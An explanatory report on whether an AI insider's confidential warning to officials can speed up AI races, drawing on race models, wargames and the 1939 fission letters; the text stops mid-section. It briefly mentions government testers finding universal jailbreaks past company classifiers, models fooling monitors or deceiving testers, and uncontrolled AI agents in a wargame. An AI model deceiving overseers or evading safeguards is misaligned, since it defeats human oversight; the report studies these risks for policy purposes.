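# Whether warning one's own government about AI risk can worsen race dynamics

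## Why an AI insider might tell officials instead of the public

People who build and test advanced AI systems sometimes learn of a danger before anyone outside their company does. Suppose a researcher testing an unreleased model finds that it can discover unknown flaws in the software that runs power stations and break in through them without human help. Management has heard the finding and plans to carry on. The researcher can tell a government office, the public, or both.

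Such a researcher is an *insider*, meaning someone who knows of an AI danger through work at or for an AI developer. The developer itself is also an insider when it warns a government, for example when its chief executive briefs ministers. A *confidential report* is a warning given to officials but not to the public, and its *recipient* is the office that receives it. A *public warning* is one that anyone can read, including rival companies and foreign states.

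Much of the published advice for researchers on AI disclosure is to take at least the details to officials. There are good reasons for this, but the advice depends on what officials do with the information, because a state that learns of a powerful new ability may want more of it and want it sooner.

### What insiders know

The model in the example is a frontier model. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Lawmakers need a criterion that is easier to measure, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, uses computation. An analysis of the bill for the Legislature describes its targets as companies that have trained a model with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that spend hundreds of millions of dollars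 on their most advanced models. Few companies can afford that, so few people see such a model before its release.

Developers also use these models in their own research, where outsiders can see little of what the models do. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) list the facts they think companies should reveal about this internal use. These are facts that an insider may know and a minister probably does not. They include how much of the company's computing power goes to internal models, how long those models run without human steering, what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether staff have tested a model's ability to fool its monitors.

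*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that without better visibility into AI development, a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that a US agency regularly interview researchers at the top three to five developers, perhaps monthly, because those researchers are often among the first to notice a dangerous ability or an unexpected trend.

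However, an insider who knows the model well may still know almost nothing about how close a rival company or a foreign programme is to building the same thing. The insider also cannot see what officials already know or what they are inclined to do. Whether a warning eases a race or worsens it depends on these facts.

### Races between companies and between states

*Race dynamics* are the pressure on competitors to trade safety for speed because each fears that another will get there first. This can happen even when no one is reckless. In a scenario that Wasil and colleagues invented to test the US government's readiness, a company's safety team asks for AI research to slow down until security and oversight catch up. The leadership also sees the danger but refuses, arguing that a less cautious developer would soon build an equally dangerous system, so the company should stay ahead and use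 its own model to work on safety.

States face the same pressure on a larger scale. A government that slows its own AI development alone risks falling behind its rivals, as Barnett points out, and it has military as well as economic incentives to keep going. In Wasil and colleagues' fictional scenario, national security officials have heard that AI research might speed itself up until people lose control of it. They do not dismiss the idea, but they rank it below competition with China. The scenario doesn't prove anything about real officials, but it shows why the researcher cannot assume that an official who receives a warning is outside the race.

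### The case for the confidential report

The most obvious reason to tell officials is that they can give orders. A newspaper reader who learns about the power-station model can worry or write to a legislator, but a government can do much more. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early-warning system that draws on interviews with 66 experts, suggests that a government could, for example, order tests of other models of similar scale to see how widespread the ability is, compel the owner to guard the model against theft, and alert allied governments that might be at risk. In the runaway-research scenario, Wasil and colleagues would have the government halt work on the dangerous system and secure its weights (the files of learned numbers that make up a model) within 48 hours. Speed matters because, as Barnett notes, nobody yet knows how to verify that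 every copy of a trained model is gone, so a government that hears late may have permanently lost some of its options.

The next reason is to give defenders time to prepare. The argument in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* is roughly that defenders need a head start on attackers, which they have only if attackers don't know the capability exists or can't get a model that has it. Attackers learn of the capability as soon as there is a public warning. The head start then depends entirely on keeping the model away from them, which a company with weak security may fail to do.

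The proposal illustrates this with a scenario much like the researcher's. Partway through training, a developer finds that a model can attack critical infrastructure. It tells a government coordinator, who passes the report to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA checks the result and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer tightens its security. Federal agencies then use the model to find flaws across several industries so they can be patched. A year later, an adversary builds a comparable model and attacks, but achieves very little.

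Each step in that chain works because the story needs it to, but the basic mechanism has worked on a smaller scale. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to unreleased versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen what goes into and comes out of a model. The testers found several ways past them, including universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. Charnock and colleagues report that the companies used the findings to strengthen their defences. Publishing the jailbreaks first would have given them to everyone else too. This was an easier case than an employee bypassing the company to report to officials, because the companies and officials were both willing to cooperate.

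Confidentiality can also help avoid a race. Charnock and colleagues argue that if the public learned that a developer had moved a large share of its computing to internal research, competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own. When a figure could worsen race dynamics, they would have the company report it privately to regulators or share it with outside reviewers under a non-disclosure agreement. Kolt and colleagues add that a duty to report safety-test results could deter developers from speeding up at the expense of safety. Anyone who worries about races therefore has a reason to favour confidential reports, and anyone who opposes them has to show that it is worse for officials to have the information than for competitors to have it.

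An insider may also prefer to tell officials because US law generally protects people more for reporting to officials than for speaking to the press. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a federal act of 2016 gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, provided that they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not cover giving the same secret to a newspaper. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) lists those to whom an employee may report a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The list includes the state attorney general, federal authorities, those with authority over employees at the company, and authorized investigators, but not journalists.

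This protection is weaker than it looks, because a dangerous ability may break no law. Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind made that complaint in their 2024 "right to warn" letter, and it still applies. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) judge it unclear whether current law would protect an employee who told a government body about a grave but lawful danger. The researcher is safer telling officials than reporters, but is still at risk.

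These arguments still allow the public to be informed. Under the early-warning proposal, defenders hear first and everyone else later. Charnock and colleagues would give the public a summary and regulators the sensitive details. In its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Microsoft similarly promises to publish a model's capabilities and risk class while taking care over details that could create security risks. The researcher could therefore tell both officials and the public, which is perhaps the natural choice, though only officials would get the sensitive details.

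### Five ways the report could backfire

So far the recipient has behaved as the researcher hoped. Kolt and colleagues, who favour reporting, also list what could go wrong with it. Malicious actors could intercept the information, the intended recipients could misuse it, or the recipients could lack the capacity to protect it, understand it or act on it. For the power-station model, five responses would do harm:

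- Acceleration: a state makes AI development or adoption faster than it would otherwise have been. Officials conclude that a rival must be close behind, and rush through permits for the company's next data centre.
- Nationalization: a state takes ownership or effective control of AI development, in whole or in part. The government moves the model into a national laboratory and decides who may work on it.
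- Militarization: a state turns AI systems or research to military or intelligence use. The company keeps the model, and an intelligence agency uses it to break into another country's grid.
- Leakage: the contents of the report reach rivals or foreign states. A foreign service steals the file and learns what its own engineers should be trying to build.
- Suppression: officials bury the finding. The recipient classifies the report and does nothing, and the researcher may no longer talk about it.

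Acceleration, nationalization, militarization, leakage and suppression can happen separately. Acceleration is about a project's pace, nationalization about who controls it, and militarization about how it is used, so a state could take over a project to slow it down. Wasil and colleagues imagine a similar case, a secure national or international project that puts safety first. They also warn that if the United States and China could not reach an agreement, the race between them might leave scientists too little time to learn how to build AI systems safely. Poor security can cause leakage without a decision by anyone in government. Suppression can happen without a cover-up, because a senior official who lacks the background to see why a finding matters may dismiss it.

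Militarization is the hardest to separate from the response the researcher wants. A model that can find flaws for engineers to patch can also find them for soldiers to exploit, so a government that has the model for defense also has it for attack. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* seems to recognize this problem. It lists, among the steps open to the US government, a credible signal that the government does not intend to turn the capability against others. Such a signal would be useful only if other states had reason to suspect that it did.

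Nationalization could also make later warnings harder. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which considers safety measures for a single government-led effort to build human-level AI, finds it unclear how far existing law would protect whistleblowers in such a project. An insider whose report led the government to take over their company might end up working for the government, with less freedom to object.

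### Which part of the government?

The government also consists of many agencies with different jobs. A cybersecurity agency might read the researcher's report as a list of flaws to patch, an intelligence agency as a description of a useful tool, and an office that promotes industry as proof of a lead worth protecting. Kolt and colleagues suggest that specialist agencies receive the information in their own fields, and that developers might show a dangerous capability to only some government bodies. They look for four qualities in a recipient: the security to keep a secret, the expertise to understand it, the authority and resources to act, and enough independence to act impartially. An office can easily have one of these without the rest; a spy agency, for example, may keep secrets very well but have no power to regulate a company.

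The list of possible recipients is still changing. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures while lawmakers attacked its "ad-hoc" AI strategy. In October, senators of both parties proposed that the secretary of defense set reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Those reports would go to a department whose main business is military.

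An insider can choose who reads a report first but has little say over where it goes next. In the early-warning proposal's example, the developer's report goes from the coordinator to CISA and then to the National Security Council during the immediate response.

### Effects and duties

Judging whether telling officials makes a race worse requires estimating the *counterfactual effect* of a warning, which is the difference between what happened after it and what would have happened without it. A state that sped up after a warning may have been about to speed up anyway. The evidence has to come from cases, such as the physicists' letters of 1939 and Anthropic's private briefings on its Mythos model in 2026.

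The other question is whether the researcher has done enough by telling the right office, even if the office then does nothing or does something terrible. *Discharging a duty* means doing enough that the duty no longer binds, whatever happens next. Whether a report discharges the duty is separate from whether it causes harm. A careful report to a sensible recipient might still set off a race, and a careless one might do no harm if nobody reads it.

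## How a warning about danger could speed up a race

Suppose the researcher with the power-station model has now told officials about it in confidence. For that report to make a race worse, four things have to be true:

1. News that an AI system is dangerous is also news that it is powerful.
2. The officials who hear the news weigh that power against what rivals have or may soon have.
3. Their response adds speed that would not have come anyway.
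4. The extra speed costs more safety than the new oversight adds.

The argument needs all four premises. If the first is false, officials hear only a reason to be careful. If the third is false, the race would have run at the same pace without the warning. The fourth is a comparison, so someone could accept the first three and still favour warning the government.

### "Dangerous" tends to mean "powerful"

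A warning that AI is dangerous can also persuade people that it is powerful and that they should help build it first. Holden Karnofsky, who at the time helped run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, illustrates this with a story in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (2023). Someone wants to convince a friend that AI could become enormously powerful within their lifetimes, and that building it too hastily could be dangerous. They start with AI's power, which is easier to grasp and which the friend must believe in before caring about the danger. The friend is impressed and sets out to help the right people build powerful AI before the wrong people do. Karnofsky sees much the same risk in messages that stress danger without explaining it, because "dangerous" tends to imply "powerful and important".

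Karnofsky writes that he has seen something like this happen in several significant cases, but he gives no examples, so readers can't check them. The logic is still hard to fault for the power-station model, because an official cannot learn of the danger without learning that the model can break in.

A model that deceives its testers or pursues goals its developers never intended, however, is dangerous partly because nobody can rely on it. Even an official who wants a weapon or an economic advantage has some reason to avoid that. Karnofsky therefore recommends the message that an AI could harm the people who build it. People who hear only that AI is dangerous may decide they should build it first, but the risk to its builders gives them a reason to go slowly and work together. He wants communicators to explain how a system could come to have such goals, since the bare claim sounds like science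 fiction.

The first premise is therefore strongest when the danger is something a person could do with the model. It is weaker when the danger is that the owner could lose control of the model, but it still applies, since a system has to be quite capable before anyone worries about that. The researcher can't simply pick the more helpful message, because if the tests show that the model can be used for hacking, the report has to include that.

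### What officials compare it with

In an earlier essay, *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Karnofsky distinguished two ways of thinking about advanced AI. In the "caution" frame, the worst outcomes come from building it in a rush, and the remedy is for everyone to coordinate and slow down. In the "competition" frame, the outcome depends mainly on which country or company develops it first. Karnofsky takes both seriously but expects people to overrate competition. He thinks people find helping the good guys beat the bad guys more exciting than helping everyone avoid an impersonal accident, and are too sure that they know who the good guys are. They also fear a hostile country more easily than a badly designed computer system, and can make a lot of money by speeding up their own side.

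By 2023 Karnofsky was applying this to governments. *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* describes governmental culture, especially in national security circles, as preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries and much less interested in dangers that threaten every country at once. He was also cautious about involving governments that year because people still knew little about the situations that new rules would have to fit, and because governments find it harder than companies to drop a rule or project that no longer makes sense. He still saw a role for governments. He wanted them to hire people who could balance competition with concern for shared dangers, and to gather intelligence on other countries' AI, partly so that they would not race against a rival who was far behind.

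This is one well-connected person's impression of officials. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly predicts that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. It adds that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. This is good evidence of how officials argue in public about regulation in general, but it is harder to know how they would respond to a specific warning. Wargames are the nearest thing to a test of that.

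TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris of one such game, Intelligence Rising, with twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers as players. The team playing the United States treated AI as a contest with China from the start, and within an hour it had blocked all chip exports to China to hold back Chinese AI. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are.

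*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes a crisis exercise in which four groups played the president's senior security advisers. In the first turn, someone has hijacked vehicles, drones and infrastructure across the United States, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who did it. Players said that if China was responsible, this was an act of war, and the United States would need to act forcefully to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. In the second turn, a week later, they learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. Players thought an effective response to such agents would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks, which they saw as incompatible with the forceful response they would have needed if China were the attacker.

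So the same people facing the same attack would choose confrontation or cooperation depending on whom they blamed. This supports Karnofsky's advice about messages and counts against any version of the second premise in which officials can only think about rivals. However, the players were responding to a disaster that had already happened, which is much more persuasive than a researcher's report about one that might. By the report's count, only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts. RAND has run many more of these exercises (Rich Girven counts 52, across nine scenarios), but a wargame with no real careers or elections at stake can only suggest how officials might reason.

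A laboratory experiment also gives the second premise some support. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up participants and had each choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

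Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people played unsafe. The best predictor of unsafe play was whether the opponent had just done it. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead, although this result was weaker and reached statistical significance in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance. Unsafe play also endangered only the player's own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm the rival and everyone else too. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that a higher estimate of the danger would slow a race by itself. News that a rival is cutting corners may matter more. An insider's report often contains such news, and if it leaks, the rival learns that the other side has stopped being careful.

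### Would the speed have come anyway?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, has changed his mind about the third premise. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He used to think that announcing milestones on the way to AGI would make rivals race harder, but he now thinks they will be racing "pretty much as hard as they can regardless". He also expects the Chinese leadership to find out what American companies are doing whether or not the American public knows, just as the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. If he is right, a warning would do little to speed up the race.

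Kokotajlo is arguing for telling the public, and he is suspicious of telling officials privately. He predicts that the leaders of a secret AGI project would bring in the White House for selfish reasons. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one whom the company had already briefed and asked for help keeping the technology from China would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. That president would also lack the expertise to judge the company's safety case, and would hesitate to bring in outside experts because each one might leak. Kokotajlo says he isn't confident in all this. If it is even partly right, though, a confidential briefing from a developer could make a later warning from an employee less likely to succeed.

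One reader of the post doubted that American companies spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the atomic project, and thought that publishing what the newest models can do would point competitors towards the right research and help them raise money. Another replied that industry insiders and investors mostly know what the models can do already. Someone else argued that a developer who honestly told the president about a superhuman AI would give the president overwhelming power, whether through crude nationalization or something subtler. A reader also suggested that companies might keep the government uninformed in the hope of provoking a regulatory shutdown.

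An anonymous reader asked Kokotajlo whether a company would still want to inform the government after the change of administration. The reader thought that discreetly alerting officials had made more sense under the first Trump administration and under Biden. A company might now fear that officials would demand access to its AI for harmful purposes, and its employees might keep quiet for the same reason. This is one person's view, but the general point seems right. Whether it makes sense to warn a government could change from one year to the next, even if the AI stays the same.

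Kokotajlo's reply also has a gap. Companies may be racing as hard as they can within limits on money, electricity, permits and law, but a government can change those limits. The space race is a fairly clear example of a state that could move faster than it had been moving. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, recount that before October 1957 the United States and the Soviet Union each knew that the other had a satellite programme. President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority, and the American Vanguard project had been delayed. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Eisenhower made Vanguard a priority again, and the first American satellite was in orbit four months later. From 1964 to 1966, NASA received more than 4% of the federal budget.

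Sputnik was a rival's public feat, and a confidential memo is unlikely to have the same effect. But Sputnik does show that a state that knows it is in a race can still speed up a great deal. How much a government could speed up in the AI race depends on what it is already doing. A warning might change very little if the government has already removed barriers for its AI companies, but it could change a lot if the government is hesitating.

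### A model of cutting corners

The fourth premise is about safety, and a state can speed up without becoming less safe. The best-known account of why speed and safety might conflict is a short mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

In the simplest version of the model, two teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the higher score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and the other team's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*, or how much worse a team considers the other's safe victory than its own. At *e* = 0 a team values both safe victories equally, while at *e*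 = 1 it considers the other team's safe victory no better than a disaster.

Now suppose that one team is ahead in capability by *D*, and both know it. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the team behind can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. It would then win with an AI that works with probability *s* − *D*, so overtaking is worth *s* − *D*. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the loser. Staying behind is at least as good as overtaking when

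(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, where *D* is its lead and *e* is enmity, or complete safety if *D* is at least as large as *e*. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%.

Armstrong and colleagues also give the leader's safety as the lead divided by enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues get the same expression as a special case of a more general model. They give the loser's safety as (1 − *e*)*D*/*e*, which is exactly *D* less than the leader's, as it should be if the loser is about to overtake.

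Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: no team knows any capabilities, each team knows only its own, or each team knows everyone's. The paper's most surprising finding is that the first is never worse than the other two, and is often much better. For two teams with maximum enmity, and capability varying between 0 and 2 so that skill matters more than cutting corners, their formulas give no chance of disaster when neither team knows any capabilities, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when each knows both. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race or just make its own victory more dangerous. Two strong teams that discover they are about equally capable both have a reason to cut corners.

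More knowledge isn't always worse, however. If enmity is 0.5 and capability varies between 0 and 1, the risk is 0% when teams know no one's capability, 56% when each knows only its own, and 42% when they also know each other's. More importantly, this information is all about capability, and the model assumes the teams already understand the danger perfectly. The finding therefore doesn't show that telling people about a danger makes it worse, although a report on the power-station model would contain news about both capability and danger.

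### Adding a warning to the model

Neither paper models a warning about danger, but one is easy to add. This report adds one below as an illustration, using numbers that don't describe any real country.

Suppose that both competitors believe only a share *d* of the true risk. When the real chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, they think it is *d*(1 − *s*). The team behind then thinks that overtaking is worth 1 − *d*(1 − *s* + *D*), and that staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)(1 − *d*(1 − *s*)). Setting the two equal and solving for the leader's safety gives

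*s* = *D*/*e* − (1 − *d*)/*d*.

When *d* is 1, the last term disappears and the original result returns. (The leader also never has to go below *s* = *D*, because at that point even a rival with no safety at all can't catch up.) With a lead of 0.2 throughout:

| Situation | Enmity (*e*) | Share of the risk believed (*d*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 0.4 | 0.8 | 25% | 75% |
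| Both sides believe the warning | 0.4 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| They believe it, and enmity doubles | 0.8 | 1 | 25% | 75% |
| They believe it, and enmity reaches its maximum | 1 | 1 | 20% | 80% |

In this example, a warning that only corrects beliefs cuts the chance of disaster from 75% to 50%. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that the effect has the same direction in their own model, where expected safety rises, or at least doesn't fall, as states come to regard a disaster as worse. But if the warning in the example also doubles enmity, the benefit is gone, and if it raises enmity to the maximum, everyone is worse off than if the insider had said nothing.

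A warning about danger could increase enmity even if officials dislike the rival no more than before. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity has two sources. One is existing rivalry. The United States would presumably have taken fewer risks to build an atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain. The other is how much power the technology gives the winner. Even bitter enemies are unlikely to take many risks for a slightly better fighter jet, because losing that race would do them little harm. An official who learns that a model can break into power stations now has more to lose if the rival builds one first. This is how the first premise could lead to the fourth.

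In the example, enmity has to rise a lot to cancel the warning's benefit. If it rises by half, from 0.4 to 0.6, the chance of disaster is 67%, still lower than the 75% before the warning. The result also depends on what people already believed. If they accepted 90% of the risk, the chance of disaster before the warning was 61%, and enmity only has to rise a little above 0.51 to cancel the benefit. If they accepted less than about 77%, safety was already as low as this lead allows, and the warning can't lower it further. A warning is therefore most likely to backfire when officials already believe most of what the insider has to tell them but haven't thought much about what the rival would do with it.

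The table also assumes that both competitors hear the warning, but a confidential report reaches only one government. This matters because the other side's willingness to overtake limits the leader's safety. If only the leader's government learns the truth, the other side still believes 80% of the risk, so the leader still can't go above 25% safety without losing. The chance of disaster stays at 75%, even though the leader now knows how bad it is. If the other side then sees the leader mobilising and its enmity doubles as a result, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. On these assumptions, warning the government that is behind would do more good. An insider can hardly be expected to write to a foreign state, but their own government could pass the warning on.

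A good objection is that acceleration can also change the lead. If enmity has doubled to 0.8, but the leader's government speeds up its best company until the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.4, the chance of safety returns to 50%. Karnofsky allows that someone in the caution frame might want haste now so that one country gets far enough ahead to take its time later. This depends on the rival not speeding up as well. A leak would have the opposite effect. With enmity at 0.4 and everyone fully informed, a theft that cuts the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 75%.

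Even if the government gets a longer lead, it may not help. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races for risky technologies, a trailing state waits to use the technology until it catches up, provided the two sides are only moderately adversarial or the trailing state is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite work by Stafford and colleagues in which a wider gap lowers risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. If so, a bigger lead protects least reliably against the rivals that officials worry about most.

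### What rivals know about each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues make this less certain by adding *decisiveness*, *m*, which measures how much a small advantage improves a state's odds. If the two states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

When *m* is zero, chance alone decides the race, and when *m* is very large, the state with even the slightest advantage wins. States cut more corners when *m* is larger, because doing so is more likely to help them win.

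Learning about a rival's capability can then make the race safer or more dangerous. If states find that they are far apart, the weaker one has little reason to gamble, but if they are close, both have reason to. In the main simulation, which sets enmity at 0.9, knowing each other's capabilities makes states safer when decisiveness (*m*) is below 6 and less safe when it is above 6. The authors think that decisiveness is low early in a field's development, when nobody knows what will work, and high near the end. They also warn that hype about rapid and certain progress could make states cut corners for no reason. Their 2023 example, the excitement over large language models, now looks like a poor one, but an accurate forecast of rapid progress could have the same effect. An insider who tells officials that the next steps are clear and the finish is close gives them reason to think that small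 leads matter.

The paper illustrates the theory with four historical races. The most relevant is the race for intercontinental missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was boasting about missile production. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of missiles by 1959. The United States built missiles as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles, when the United States had 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that if the Soviet Union had credibly shown how many missiles it had, the dangerous build-up might never have happened.

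Of the four cases, this one is the closest to a confidential report that backfires. Officials received an alarming private estimate that few people could check, it was badly wrong, and they acted on it. An AI insider is in a somewhat better position because they know their own company's model firsthand. But they usually know far less about the rival's, and if the report doesn't address that, officials will make their own assumptions. A careful insider would state plainly in the report how little they know about anyone else's progress.

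Secrecy has also prevented a race. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s, and its rivals did not start programmes of their own in response, because they didn't know how far it had got. The other two cases are the space race, in which each side could see that the other was close, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states know that they are far behind and don't try to catch up. All four cases were chosen to illustrate the theory, so their good fit is weak evidence for it.

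In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's work is also dangerous, as in one extension, each state benefits less from its own caution, so both take less care. AI probably resembles this extension, since a company in second place can also lose control of an AI system.

### Newer models and what they leave out

Models from the past year disagree about whether knowing the danger would slow anyone down. The most pessimistic, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), starts from the standard theory of investment, in which the risk of an expensive mistake is a reason to wait. In a race to AGI, however, the catastrophe would hit everyone. If a state expects to suffer equally whether it or its rival builds the fatal system, the risk of catastrophe doesn't affect its choice, and only the prize for being first does. Even a convincing warning would then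 have no effect on the decision to race.

That result depends on the danger being the same whoever wins. If a state thinks its own restraint would make a catastrophe less likely, it has something to gain by holding back, and the danger no longer cancels out when it compares racing with restraint.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also concludes that competing states will choose less safety than would be best for the world. It treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. In this account, defeat by a rival is immediate and the harm from misaligned AI comes later. The paper's equation for national security scores a state by its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, with no term for a disaster. States that care only about relative capability will neglect safety, but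 a warning is meant to make them care about something else, so the equation can't show that warnings fail.

Other recent work is more hopeful. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states choosing between racing towards superintelligence and pausing, and finds cost thresholds at which pausing becomes each state's own best choice. The leading state may pause from a position of strength, while the state behind is more tempted to cut corners. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. On this view, an insider who convinces officials that the danger is greater than they thought might also convince them that pausing is in their own interest, though it is unclear whether one warning would be enough.

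All these models omit much of what the researcher needs to know. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, capability is fixed, so a team can go faster only by being less safe. A real government can also pay for more computers or more safety research. It can merge several companies into one project, which would usually help, since Armstrong and colleagues find that fewer competitors generally means less risk. Nobody in the model inspects anyone's work, so the new oversight in the fourth premise has to be added from outside the model. The two sides can't negotiate either, though both papers mention agreements as a possible solution.

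The biggest omission in these models is the division of government into separate institutions. Each side is a single player with one set of beliefs, and it acts on whatever it learns. In the models, a report to a cybersecurity regulator therefore has the same effect as the same report to a defence ministry. In practice, the report might change what officials at the regulator believe about the danger, while at the ministry it might mainly change how much officials fear losing the race.

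## The letters that started the atomic programmes, 1939 to 1942

Between April 1939 and April 1942, scientists in Germany, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union told their governments about nuclear fission, and the four governments responded very differently.

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, discovered nuclear fission, in which a uranium atom splits in two after a neutron hits it. The split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split more atoms, so a chain reaction seemed possible, and perhaps an explosion. They published in January 1939. Kant (2002), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, writes that physicists all over the world very quickly saw that fission might make a bomb possible. The main obstacle was that less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that splits most easily. It is chemically identical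 to the rest, so separating it is slow and very expensive.

Unlike the power-station researcher, none of these writers wanted their government to hold back. They reported a danger and asked for more work on the technology that caused it, so a state that sped up was following their advice. The letters are therefore poor evidence that a plea for caution backfires, but better evidence on whether a confidential report can make a state move faster and what it must contain to do so.

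### Germany hears first

On 24 April 1939, Paul Harteck, a Hamburg chemist who advised the German army on explosives, and his assistant Wilhelm Groth wrote to Erich Schumann, the head of research at Army Ordnance, the War Office's weapons department. In the letter, quoted in English on the history website Weapons and Warfare, they said that nuclear physics would probably make possible an explosive many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, and that the first country to use it would have an "unsurpassable advantage over the others".

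That sounds like fear of a rival, but Harteck later gave a different reason. Kant quotes him as saying in 1967 that German scientists got no support for pure science: "The War Office had the money and so we went to them."

Harteck waited until 22 August for a positive answer. *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023) reports that the army had already opened a nuclear section on 15 June. Shortly before the war began, the army took over the work of a group of physicists known as the Uranium Club, drafting some of them and seizing their equipment. In January 1940 it took half of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin, whose Dutch director had to leave because he refused to become a German citizen. So within nine months of the letter, the state had nationalized and militarized much of the research.

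The letter did not speed up the German programme much. Two years later, the Uranium Club had a good theory of how a reactor might work and was running small experiments. The programme employed fewer than a hundred people and, by Popp and de Klerk's account, cost about 10 million marks (a few million dollars) over the entire war.

Even that may not have been the letter's doing. Popp and de Klerk write that Schumann had already told his staff to collect every publication on fission, after French physicists reported in March that a chain reaction looked possible. Another physicist, Georg Joos, alerted the education ministry in April, and an industrial scientist, Nikolaus Riehl, also approached the army. In June Siegfried Flügge, a physicist at Hahn's institute, published an article on using nuclear energy, and later a simplified version in a newspaper. According to Kant, the army decided to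 take uranium more seriously after Flügge's article. If so, an article that anyone in London or New York could read may have influenced the German army as much as the confidential letter did.

### Einstein, Szilard and $6,000

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States, feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. He and Albert Einstein prepared the *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (1939), which Einstein signed on 2 August. Einstein pointed out that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over, and that the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American uranium experiments. He asked only that the government support uranium research, and suggested looking for private donors and suitably equipped industrial laboratories.

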